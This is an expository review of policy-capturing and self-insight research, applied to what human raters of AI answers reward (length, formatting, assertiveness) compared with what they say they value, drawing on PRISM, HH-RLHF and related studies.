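Separate models for each judge, like Hammond's and Hoffman's, avoid mixing different judges' policies, but they require hundreds of comparisons from each rater. Chen and colleagues had about 21 ratings per participant. The alternative is to pool everyone's judgments in one model, but this can hide disagreement. If half the raters give headings a weight of 0.5 and the other half give them a weight of -0.5, the pooled weight will be close to zero, even though no rater's own weight is.

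A multilevel model treats the raters' weights on a cue as spread around an average and pulls each rater's estimate toward that average, more strongly for raters with few judgments. Movva and colleagues fitted such a model to Community Alignment. Raters differed most on whether they liked paragraphs or bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42 in the weights. The standard error for a rater with 25 comparisons is 0.4, close to that spread, so the model's estimate would depend about equally on the rater's own choices and the group average. With 400 comparisons, the rater's own choices would count for about 95%. The usual version assumes a bell-shaped spread, so it would describe two opposed camps badly. *Analyzing Policy Capturing Data Using Structural Equation Modeling for Within-Subject Experiments (SEMWISE)* (Weijters and Baumgartner, 2019) offers another approach that lets weights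 vary between people and also allows for measurement error.

#### Measures of importance

Researchers often compare cues by their standardized weights, but other measures of importance give different results when cues correlate. An example is a rater whose scores have standardized weights of 0.5 on length and 0.1 on detail, where length and detail correlate at 0.7.

| Measure | Length | Detail |
|---|---|---|
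| Standardized weight | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Simple correlation with the scores | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Explained variance lost if the cue is dropped | 0.13 | 0.005 |

Detail looks almost as important as length by the simple correlation but negligible by the loss in explained variance. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (Lane, Murphy and Marques, 1982) argues for the raw weight, such as the change in rating for each extra 100 words, because it does not depend on how the cues correlate. Raw weights are also safer for comparing two datasets, since the standardized weight of length will be larger wherever answers vary more in length. But standardized weights are more practical for judging whether length matters more than headings, because the raw weights of those two cues are in different units and can't be compared.

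In a logistic model, a rater who chooses more randomly has smaller weights on every cue. It is therefore better to compare raters by the ratios of their weights, such as how many extra headings make up for 100 fewer words.

### Testing the model on new cases

A model with several cues tends to fit the data used to estimate it better than new data, so researchers hold some cases back for testing, as Hammond did with half of his patients. With AI answers, it is best to hold out whole prompts. Otherwise the same answer may appear in one comparison used for fitting and another used for testing, which makes the test too easy. Success on held-out prompts shows only that the weights also predict judgments for prompts of the same kind.

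The model's accuracy should also be compared with the highest accuracy possible, because even a perfect model can't predict a rater's random slips. If a rater who sees the same pairs twice makes the same choice 80% of the time, and all the pairs are equally hard, the best possible model would predict about 89% of choices. A model that predicts 75% is then about 14 percentage points below the limit, rather than 25.

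### What a good fit does not show

Hoffman's word "paramorphic" applies to all of these models, because a weighted sum can reproduce judgments that came from some other process. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compare weighted sums with simpler rules such as "take-the-best". A person using this rule checks the most valid cue first, chooses on that cue alone if the options differ on it, and otherwise moves on to the next cue.

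Suppose a rater compares two answers by checking first whether each is correct, then whether it is detailed, then whether it has headings, and decides by the first cue on which they differ. Each cue is either present or absent. A weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 makes exactly the same choices, even though the rater never adds anything up, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together, and 2 is more than 1.

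Linear models also do well when a judge looks for combinations of cues. Suppose a rater gives a high score only to answers that are both detailed and well organized, and a low score to all others. If half of the answers have each quality and the two are independent, the best weighted sum correlates 0.82 with the rater's scores. If the qualities correlate at 0.6, the correlation with the scores rises to 0.91. The sum works because each quality can only help an answer. It would fail if a cue's effect changed direction, for example if the rater liked jokes in casual answers and disliked them equally in serious ones.

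Linear models do not always describe judgments best. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' judgments of mental disorder from personality profiles. Models that included the scatter of a patient's scores fitted better than a plain weighted sum. In a simulated naval air-defence task, *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task* found that decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the cues, performed better than logistic regression both in fit and on new cases. Hammond eventually regretted emphasising multiple regression so much, and noted that the lens model does not require it.

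A researcher needs cases on which such models disagree to tell them apart. Hogarth and Karelaia found that sensible models made different predictions in only 8% to 30% of the cases they examined, so a random sample may contain few useful ones. The difference can still matter for AI. For example, if a rater rejects every answer that contains a false claim, extra length will never change the verdict, but a linear model with length as a continuous cue implies that enough extra words would make up for the falsehood.

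### Why a captured weight may not be an effect

When the answers come from ordinary use, a captured weight is an association. Suppose a rater's scores put a standardized weight of 0.5 on accuracy and none on length, and accuracy and length correlate at 0.6. A researcher who measures only length will find that it has a weight of 0.3. More data would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Measuring accuracy as well would correct it in this case, but the researcher can't be sure that no other cue is missing.

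Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause raters' choices. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability won much less often. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so the result is probably weak evidence of how raters feel about the environment. They also point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats length and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) as attributes that can correlate with human preferences without being what people want. Associations are therefore useful for predicting what a reward model might learn, but they are a poor basis for concluding that raters want longer answers.

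To estimate a cue's effect, the researcher has to change the cue. Aguinis and Bradley recommend experiments with constructed cases for this reason. With AI answers, the researcher can make *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an answer that differ in one cue. For example, one version has headings and the other has the same sentences without them. If the version with headings wins 57% of the time, headings raise the log odds of winning by about 0.28 for these raters and answers.

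Some cues are hard to change alone. To make an answer longer, an editor has to add facts, examples or repetition. Raters may like added facts but dislike repetition, so length may have no single effect. If a language model rewrites the answers, it may also change the tone, so someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should check the pairs for other differences.

When two answers differ only in whether they have headings, raters may give headings more weight than they would in ordinary work, where answers differ in many other ways. One remedy is to have some raters compare the version with headings to a third answer, and other raters compare the version without headings to that same answer. This takes more comparisons, but the choices are closer to the ones raters normally make. The prompts should also vary, since headings may improve assembly instructions but spoil a condolence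 letter.

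## Do judges know their own cue weights?

Policy capturing can take hundreds of judgments from each rater, whereas asking a rater what matters takes a few minutes. How useful the answer is depends on *self-insight*, the degree to which a judge's stated weights agree with the captured weights. Early studies suggested that judges have little self-insight. Later studies found more, and showed that some of the apparent lack came from how researchers measured it.

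### Two ways to measure self-insight

Hoffman's method of dividing 100 points among the cues is still common, but judges can also rate each cue from 1 to 9, compare the cues in pairs, or estimate how many of 50 judgments a cue affected. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British family doctors, reviews these methods and their results. In 1975, Cook and Stewart tried seven methods on judgments of applications for financial aid, which had three cues, and applications to graduate school, which had seven. The choice of method made little difference, but the stated weights did much worse on the task with more cues. With three cues, they explained 72% to 76% of the variance in judgments, while a fitted regression explained 79% to 83%. With seven cues, the stated weights explained 49% to 58% and the regression 67% to 76%.

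Once researchers have both sets of weights, they can correlate the stated weights with the captured weights across the cues. Or they can put the stated weights into an equation and see whether it predicts the same judgments as the captured weights do. These comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a rater of AI answers has these weights, with both sets scaled to add up to 100:

| Cue | Captured weight | Stated weight |
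|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 | 20 |
| Detail | 30 | 30 |
| Organization | 10 | 50 |

The two sets of weights correlate at -0.95, so this rater seems to have the order of importance backwards. But if each pair of cues correlates at 0.7 among the answers, the two sets predict scores that correlate at 0.94. Long answers are usually also detailed and well organized, so they score highly under either set. If the cues were uncorrelated, the predicted scores would correlate at only 0.62.

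The two sets of weights give very different predictions for unusual answers. For an answer that is two standard deviations above average in length, two below average in organization, and average in detail, the captured weights predict a score 1.0 points above average (0.6 × 2 - 0.1 × 2), while the stated weights predict a score 0.6 points below average. So when cues are correlated, a rater's stated weights can predict ordinary judgments well even if the rater is badly wrong about which cue matters.

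Correlating the weights has a different weakness, because it ignores how spread out they are. If a rater's captured weights on four cues are 70, 15, 15 and 0, and the stated weights are 30, 25, 25 and 20, the correlation is 0.93. Yet the rater has understated the main cue by 40 points and given 20 points to a cue that had no influence. The average gap between the weights, 20 points per cue here, would show these errors.

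### Many stated cues, few captured ones

The early studies found that kind of flattening. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed them in 1971 and, according to Harries, observed that judges overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate that of a few major ones. In a 1970 study, 131 students assessed nations based on four cues. Of these students, 98% said they had used all four, but their judgments showed that only 26% had.

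Harries found a similar pattern among family doctors, who judged how likely they would be to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. Each patient was described by 12 or 13 cues, about four of which influenced the average doctor. When the doctors rated the importance of the cues, they overrated some. Their stated policies also resembled one another more than the policies captured from their judgments did. If raters of AI answers are like these doctors, a survey of their priorities will suggest more agreement than their choices show.

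In most studies that compared the two, judges' stated weights predicted their judgments better than an equation that weighted every cue equally. But when 89 physicians assessed patients with rheumatoid arthritis, equal weights predicted better than stated weights for 49 of them. Harries describes average self-insight as moderate, with wide differences between people, which seems a fair summary of these mixed results.

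The tendency to spread points evenly can also make self-insight look better or worse than it is. A judge who always reports nearly equal weights will seem insightful on a task where all the cues matter about equally, but not on one where one or two dominate. Harries suggests that this may be why self-insight fell with the number of cues in Cook and Stewart's study but rose in a later one. Measured self-insight may depend on how many of the available cues people leave unused.

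### Plausible theories in place of memories

Judges readily answer questions about their own cue weights, even if they can't observe them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people explain a judgment by asking themselves whether a factor is a plausible cause of that kind of judgment, rather than by remembering how they reached it. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only be reporting a general theory of why people enjoy parties. The theory is often right, so her answer may be correct without any introspection.

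Their main test was an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor and judged the applicant's intelligence, sympathy, flexibility and likability. The researchers varied five details between copies so that they could measure each one's true effect. These details included whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who saw only a short description of each detail, not the application, predicted its influence.

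| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | -0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that an academic record ought to count, but were inaccurate about their other judgments. In both cases their reports closely resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

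This experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on only five points, one for each detail, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The points are also group averages. Each woman read only one application, so the study could not compare any one person's report with her own weights. Critics who later reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their own reasons.

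Another of their experiments is closer to the work of a rater. Students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Most students who saw the warm version found the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike the teacher. Similarly, a rater who likes the tone of an AI answer might judge its explanation clearer and then give clarity as the reason for choosing it.

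Nisbett and Wilson were surprised that almost all the studies in Slovic and Lichtenstein's review had found at least some agreement between stated and captured weights. They attributed the agreement to training. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers learn explicit rules about which indicators should count, so they could state roughly the right weights before seeing any cases. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to ask judges for their weights both before and after the task, or ask them what weights an average colleague uses.

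Reilly and Doherty made the before-and-after comparison in 1989 with 40 students who assessed jobs described by 19 cues. Harries lists average correlations between stated and captured weights of 0.20 for weights stated before the task and 0.44 for weights stated afterwards. The students therefore knew something after the task that went beyond their general theories. They may have observed how they judged, or simply noticed which jobs they had rated highly.

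### Recognizing a policy without being able to state it

Perhaps judges know their weights but are bad at turning them into numbers. People are generally poor at estimating the strength of relationships between variables. In studies that Harries cites, they failed to notice correlations of 0.2 and 0.4, and called correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 small. A rater may know that detail impresses her but not know whether to give it 30 points or 60.

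Reilly and Doherty got around this problem in the 1989 study, and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), by asking each student to pick out their own policy from an array of the participants' captured policies. Many succeeded, far more than would have by guessing. This is hard to explain if people have only a shared theory of how students choose jobs or room-mates, since such a theory would not help them tell their own policy from another student's.

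However, a student can succeed in this test without knowing all her weights. If she knows that she cares unusually strongly about smoking, she can look for the policy with a high weight on smoking and ignore the rest. The test's difficulty also depends on how similar the policies in the array are. For this reason, Harries thought the recognition results supported no stronger conclusion than the stated weights did.

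The results for doctors were different. Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, asked 32 British family doctors to find their own policies among those of their colleagues. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those the researchers had captured from their decisions. This might suggest that they did not base their stated policies on a stable picture of how they prescribe, but it is not firm evidence, because stated policies tend to be similar from doctor to doctor and are therefore harder to tell apart.

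In their second study, Harries and colleagues had thirty doctors choose which pieces of information to reveal about each patient before making a decision. This let them record what each doctor looked at separately from what influenced the decision. The doctors' ratings of importance resembled the pattern of what they looked at but not the pattern of what they used, which suggests that they knew what they had looked at. A doctor may check every patient's weight and remember doing so, even if it almost never changes the prescription. This would explain why judges overstate minor cues. Similarly, a rater who carefully reads the sources at the end of every AI answer may sincerely report that sources matter, even though they never affect which answer the rater chooses.

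Training studies offer another, ambiguous hint. Telling judges how the cues relate to the criterion improves their accuracy, but Harries reports that adding a description of their own captured weights brings no further improvement. Judges may already know their weights, or they may not know how to use the description.

### When the captured weights are wrong

All of these comparisons treat the captured weights as the truth and the stated weights as an attempt to match them. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) objects that both are attempts to recover the same hidden process. The researcher fits a statistical model to the judgments, while the judge relies on reflection. If the results differ, either attempt may have failed.

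Rakow gives an example in which the error came from the statistical model. An equation with seven cues predicted the probability that a university would offer an applicant a place. Rakow ran the same regression on the equation's predictions as on the judgments of human participants, and only five of the seven cues were statistically significant. If a person had judged exactly as the equation did and truthfully reported using seven cues, researchers would have concluded that the person was exaggerating the number.

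This casts doubt on counts like the 26% of students who used all four cues. Suppose a judge rates 50 cases on seven uncorrelated cues, and a regression explains 70% of the variance. The standard error of each standardized weight is then about 0.085, so a cue needs a weight of about 0.17 to be significant. A cue with a true weight of 0.10 would reach significance about one time in five. The other four times, a researcher who counts significant cues would record that the judge had ignored it. Judges may therefore seem to overstate minor cues partly because regressions fail to detect small weights. This can't account for all of the overstatement, because it doesn't explain why judges understate the cues that matter most.

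Judges may also misreport how they use cues because the question doesn't fit their rule. Dividing 100 points among cues suits someone who adds them up, but a rater may first reject any answer with a false claim and then compare the remaining answers on detail alone. No division of points describes that rule, so the rater can't report it accurately. When Rakow offered mental health practitioners descriptions of several kinds of rule, many chose ones in which the information they looked for depended on what they had already found, or in which strength on one cue could not make up for weakness on another.

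### Choices between homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, dealt with several of these problems at once. Their five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. In two studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical rental homes. A table described each pair on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films described by attributes such as the quality of the plot and the dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

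Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three simple rules and said how far each one matched what they had done:

- Choose on a single attribute and ignore the rest.
- Decide which attributes count, and give all of those the same weight.
- For each attribute, note only which option is better, not by how much.

The researchers fitted models with and without these rules to each person's choices. A full weighted sum, with graded weights and graded attribute values, best described only 40% of people. Earlier studies of this kind of choice had assumed that everyone used one. That assumption can make an accurate report look wrong. If someone always picks the home with less traffic, and a researcher fits nine unrestricted weights to those choices, chance will give some of the other eight attributes small weights. The person's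 correct report that only traffic mattered will then seem incomplete.

The average correlation between a participant's stated and captured weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. The weights differed by an average of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, respectively, on a scale from -1 to 1. The small differences for homes suggest there was not a large amount of flattening, which the high correlations alone could not rule out.

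About half the participants in the studies of homes had decided on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Without such participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. To check whether people were merely good at knowing which attributes they had ignored, Morris and colleagues also looked only at each person's three most important attributes. The averages were then 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, and 0.42 for films. Most of the self-insight about homes remained after these checks, but the result for films became rather modest.

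People were less accurate about their rules than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three rules, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The observers served as a stricter version of the control that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and tried to work out that person's weights and rules. The researchers paid observers, but not the original participants, a bonus for accurate answers. The participants still did better. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes, where the observers averaged about 0.63, and 0.25 higher for films, where the observers averaged about 0.32. Much, but not all, of what the participants reported could therefore have been inferred from their choices.

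The participants' advantage might have come from remembering earlier decisions about where to live, or from private theories about their own tastes, rather than from introspection. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who were demographically similar to their participant also did no better.

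These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

Individuals' accuracy about their own cue weights ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained the differences. People who scored highly on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were no more accurate. An AI company therefore can't identify raters with good self-insight by asking them how well they know themselves.

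### What separates high from low self-insight

The average correlations between stated and captured weights vary widely. The 1992 values below are converted from figures in Harries's review. The conversion assumes that all four figures are on the transformed scale (Fisher's z), as Harries says the highest is. If the figures are ordinary correlations instead, the 1992 values would be somewhat higher but in the same order.

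| Study | Task | Number of cues | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and Doherty (1989), stated before judging | Jobs | 19 | 0.20 |
| Reilly and Doherty (1989), stated after judging | Jobs | 19 | 0.44 |
| Reilly and Doherty (1992), uncorrelated cues | Room-mates | 6 | 0.41 |
| Reilly and Doherty (1992), uncorrelated cues | Room-mates | 12 | 0.60 |
| Reilly and Doherty (1992), realistically correlated cues | Room-mates | 6 | 0.58 |
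| Reilly and Doherty (1992), realistically correlated cues | Room-mates | 12 | 0.73 |
| Morris and colleagues | Homes | 9 | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| Morris and colleagues | Films | 9 | 0.57 |

For raters of AI answers, the most important difference is probably how the cues appear. The people choosing homes saw nine labelled rows, and the questions afterwards used the same labels. A rater has to find the cues in two passages of text, and may respond to a confident tone or a tidy layout without naming it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that few real choices come in tables, and that people may be less aware of less explicit attributes. None of the studies in the table tested raters with unlabelled text, so 0.80 is better read as what people can manage in favourable conditions than as an estimate for raters. Labels alone are not enough, though, since the films also had them.

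Correlated cues make self-insight harder to measure, because they make the captured weights less precise. Suppose a judge's true weights have a standard deviation of 0.2 across the cues, and the regression estimates each one with a standard error of 0.1 when the cues are uncorrelated. A perfect report of the true weights would then correlate about 0.89 with the captured weights. If each cue shares three-quarters of its variance with the others, the standard errors double and the correlation falls to about 0.71. This may have lowered the result for films, since real films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too.

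Yet Reilly and Doherty's students did better with realistically correlated cues than with uncorrelated ones. It is unclear why, but the regressions also fitted these students' judgments better, so they may have judged more consistently when the room-mates seemed like real people.

With AI answers, errors in measuring the cues can be a bigger problem than the correlations alone. In the earlier example of a rater who cares only about accuracy, length got a regression weight of 0.24 because the accuracy scores were imperfect. If that rater says "I ignore length", a researcher who trusts the regression will count that true statement as a failure of self-insight.

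Raters may also know that a cue influences them and prefer not to admit it. A rater instructed to choose accurate and helpful answers has little reason to admit choosing an answer for its length. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some of their subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and Morris and colleagues expect less accurate reports about choices that involve social bias. This is less of a problem when people choose homes, because few people mind admitting that they dislike traffic.

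Raters who hide their weights out of embarrassment state the same weights as raters who don't know their own, but a developer can still check whether raters are repeating their instructions. Nisbett and Wilson's proposed controls include asking judges what weights they were taught to use. If a rater's stated weights closely match the guidelines and predict that rater's choices no better than the guidelines do, asking the rater gave the developer no new information. Like any test of weights, this one should include pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate.

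## What raters of AI responses reward, and what they say matters to them

Most of what psychologists know about self-insight comes from studies of people judging jobs, patients and homes. Researchers who study raters of AI answers first estimated what the raters reward, and only later compared this with what the raters say matters to them.

### Assertiveness and agreement

Raters usually give an answer one overall score, although it may contain several kinds of error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) examined which errors these scores reflect. The scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but underrepresented factual errors.

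One possible reason is that raters miss factual errors. Hosking and Blunsom had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived. Chen and colleagues summarize this as raters judging assertive answers to be more factual than they are. So a rater who cares only about accuracy can still reward an assertive tone. A policy-capturing regression that uses raters' accuracy scores would have the same bias.

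Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people prefer answers that agree with the user. Agreement is harder to measure than assertiveness because it depends on the reader as well as the text. The same answer about gun control can agree with one user and contradict another. A researcher who pools many raters and measures only the text could therefore find no effect, even if every rater rewarded agreement.

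In the same year, Li and colleagues compared the preferences of people and AI judges on factors chosen in advance. Later papers cite their work for biases that people and AI judges share and for factors on which they differ. Wedgwood and colleagues later made a similar comparison without choosing the factors in advance. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared, and the models agreed with people on roughly 70% of them. GPT-5.1 and Claude favoured answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests less than people did, by about six percentage points. All three models favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people leaned toward flexibility and accepting uncertainty.

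On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so GPT-5.1 must have been rewarding something that Reddit users penalized. For academic questions, this seems to have been length and formality. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may change the weights in the data, and even reverse some of them.

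### The same cue in different datasets

Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to discover features in seven feedback datasets, which allows a wider comparison. HH-RLHF contains comparisons that Anthropic published for training helpful and harmless assistants. The LMArena data come from visitors to a public website who vote between two models' answers, and the Reddit data come from votes on comments that people wrote. The table shows how much some of the features change an answer's predicted chance of winning when both answers are the same length.

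| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | -14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | -14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than staying neutral | -8 |
| PRISM | Declines to express personal opinions on controversial topics | -14 |
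| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | -31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | -48 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and omits criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Only the preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting appeared consistently across the datasets. The effect of assertiveness varied by setting. Reddit users rewarded unqualified answers, and HH-RLHF raters penalized uncertainty. PRISM participants, many of whom were discussing subjects like abortion and religion, penalized definitive opinions but also disliked answers that took no position. People may want confidence about how to fix a bicycle but not about a moral dispute. The HH-RLHF feature also combines uncertainty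 with deflection, so raters may have penalized it partly because they wanted an answer of some kind.

Several other weights changed sign across datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasized harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues call the Reddit preference "anti-sycophantic", but an answer that criticizes a plan doesn't necessarily disagree with the user, who may also have doubts about it.

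Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for effects of tone in HH-RLHF and found almost none. The correlation with being the chosen answer was about 0.017 for positive sentiment and -0.007 for politeness markers. Chosen answers averaged only 16 characters longer than rejected ones, or about three words. Refusal rates were nearly identical for chosen and rejected answers, at 72% to 73%.

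These figures probably understate what the raters rewarded. Each HH-RLHF entry is a whole conversation, and in the examples that Oprea and Bâra print, the two versions in a pair differ only in the last reply. The average length of about 950 characters and the very high refusal rate suggest that Oprea and Bâra measured whole conversations. If so, most of the text was the same in both versions, and the correlations would be close to zero even if raters had cared about tone. The average difference in length avoids this problem because subtracting one length from the other removes the shared text. HH-RLHF therefore gives better evidence of a weak preference for length than of a weak preference for politeness.

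The refusal rates may also combine two opposite preferences, which can cancel out in a pooled average. According to Movva and colleagues, HH-RLHF raters wanted the model to refuse violent or illegal requests but disliked it when the model deflected other requests.

### Why the weights differ

Part of the explanation is that raters chose between different answers, as the comparison of PRISM with Community Alignment illustrated. The requests also differed. LMArena visitors voted heavily against refusals, but Movva and colleagues found that many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that the competing answer often contained unsafe content. People who type such a request into a public website presumably want it fulfilled. HH-RLHF raters, who were judging answers for a company that wanted a harmless assistant, preferred refusals of similar requests.

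Communities also have different norms. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) modelled votes in 45 Reddit communities using 19 attributes of the comments. To measure an attribute such as formality, they had a large language model rewrite comments at several levels of formality without changing the content, and trained a smaller model to recognize the difference. Another model then learned how much attention to give each attribute in each community. Verbosity mattered in scholarly communities, sarcasm and directness in communities devoted to conflict, and empathy in support groups. Attributes with high attention tended to correlate with the votes, although attention weights are not regression weights.

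Careless choices can't explain the changes of sign, because carelessness shrinks weights without reversing them. When developers mix datasets, opposite weights may partly cancel out, and the resulting reward model may fit neither group of raters.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports a more optimistic finding, that a small set of preferences generalizes across datasets and topics. The two findings are compatible if people everywhere respond to much the same cues but weight them differently. A developer could then reuse the cues from one dataset in another, but would have to estimate the weights again.

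### The PRISM lens-model study

We can't tell from these comparisons whether raters know their own weights, because that requires stated and captured weights from the same people. Chen and colleagues had both for the 1,396 participants in PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023.

Before talking to any model, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to report how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. Among the seven attributes that appeared again in later questions, helpfulness had the highest average (90), followed by factuality (89), fluency (87), safety (81), diversity of viewpoints (76), creativity (70) and fit with the participant's own values (54). Participants then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis used 29,347 of these first answers.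 Their median length was 57 words, and the median gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was 52 points.

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features of each answer. Seven were *text proxies*, each designed to stand for one of the attributes on the sliders. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words. The other five features, including length, were not in the survey. The regression was

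rating = a + b_1 x_1 + ... + b_12 x_12 + model effect + position effect + error

The constant a differs by conversation, so the weights come only from comparing answers to the same prompt. The model effect accounts for the average appeal of each of the 21 models. Without it, length would get a positive weight merely because the better models wrote more.

| Feature | Attribute it stood for | Rating points per standard deviation |
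|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Own values | 0.83 |
| Viewpoint phrases ("critics", "both sides") | Diversity | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
| Praise or validation ("great question") | None | 0.09 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 0.05 |
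| Variety of vocabulary | Creativity | -0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factuality | -0.51 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" disclaimers | None | -2.14 |

Length had the largest weight. The weights on positive sentiment and on phrases like "great question" were close to zero, as in HH-RLHF, and here the measurements came from single answers. Simple politeness and compliments therefore seem to add little to an answer's rating. This finding doesn't cover agreement, since an answer can agree with the user without any of these phrases.

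The twelve features leave most of the variation in ratings within conversations unexplained. Model and position alone accounted for 19.5% of this variation, and adding all twelve features raised the share to 25.6%. Adding only the seven text proxies raised it to 22.6%, and adding only the five features missing from the survey raised it to 23.1%.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Length still had a positive weight, but only 1.84. The weight for relevance fell to 1.12 and the weight for refusal language to -0.81, while similarity to the participant's self-description had no effect. The smaller weights may mean that longer first answers were also better in ways the features didn't measure, or that people give two answers from one model more similar ratings. The first-answer weights correctly predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of these comparisons,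 only a little better than chance.

Length may influence ratings partly by changing how people perceive an answer's other qualities. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite first answer on the seven attributes. They rated answers that were longer than their competitors as more factual and informative (a standardized association of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the count of numbers and capitalized words) and as covering more viewpoints. They rated answers with lists and headings as more helpful. These associations are weak, but they fit what Hosking and Blunsom found for assertiveness. Participants may have treated visible features as signs of qualities they could not easily check.

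### Do stated priorities predict the weights?

The central test was whether people who said they cared more about an attribute also rewarded it more in their ratings. Most participants put several sliders near the top, so Chen and colleagues compared each slider with the same person's other sliders. They then let the weight on each attribute depend on this relative priority:

weight for person i = b + g S_i

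S_i is person i's stated priority for the attribute, in standard deviations from that person's average, and b is the weight for someone whose priority is average. If g is 2, someone whose priority is one standard deviation higher gives the attribute two more rating points per standard deviation. If g is zero, stated priorities don't predict the weight.

Chen and colleagues estimated g using three measures of the same attributes:

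- The *text proxy*, such as the count of numbers and capitalized words for factuality.
- A *lens composite*, which combines all twelve features, weighted by how well each one predicts the attribute that participants said they perceived.
- An *aggregate profile* of the model that wrote the answer, which is other participants' average perception of that model on the attribute.

They built the lens composites and profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so no one's perceptions were used to predict their own ratings. With all three measures in one regression, the average g over the seven attributes was 0.00 (SE 0.09) for text proxies, 0.33 (SE 0.14) for lens composites and 0.85 (SE 0.23) for profiles.

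A researcher using only text proxies would have concluded that raters do not know what they value, while one using only profiles would have concluded that they have some self-insight. After correction for multiple comparisons, profiles differed significantly from proxies, but lens composites did not differ significantly from either.

Even 0.85 is a small effect on a 100-point scale where a participant's ratings in one conversation typically spanned 52 points. The effect also varied, with g at 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for fluency but only 0.31 for creativity and 0.17 for fit with the participant's own values. The result for values is not surprising, because other people's reports that a model reflects their values are little evidence that it reflects the participant's.

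### Rival explanations

If raters had poor insight into their own judgments, the link between their stated priorities and their ratings should be weak however researchers measure the attributes. The result for profiles is therefore evidence that raters have at least some self-insight.

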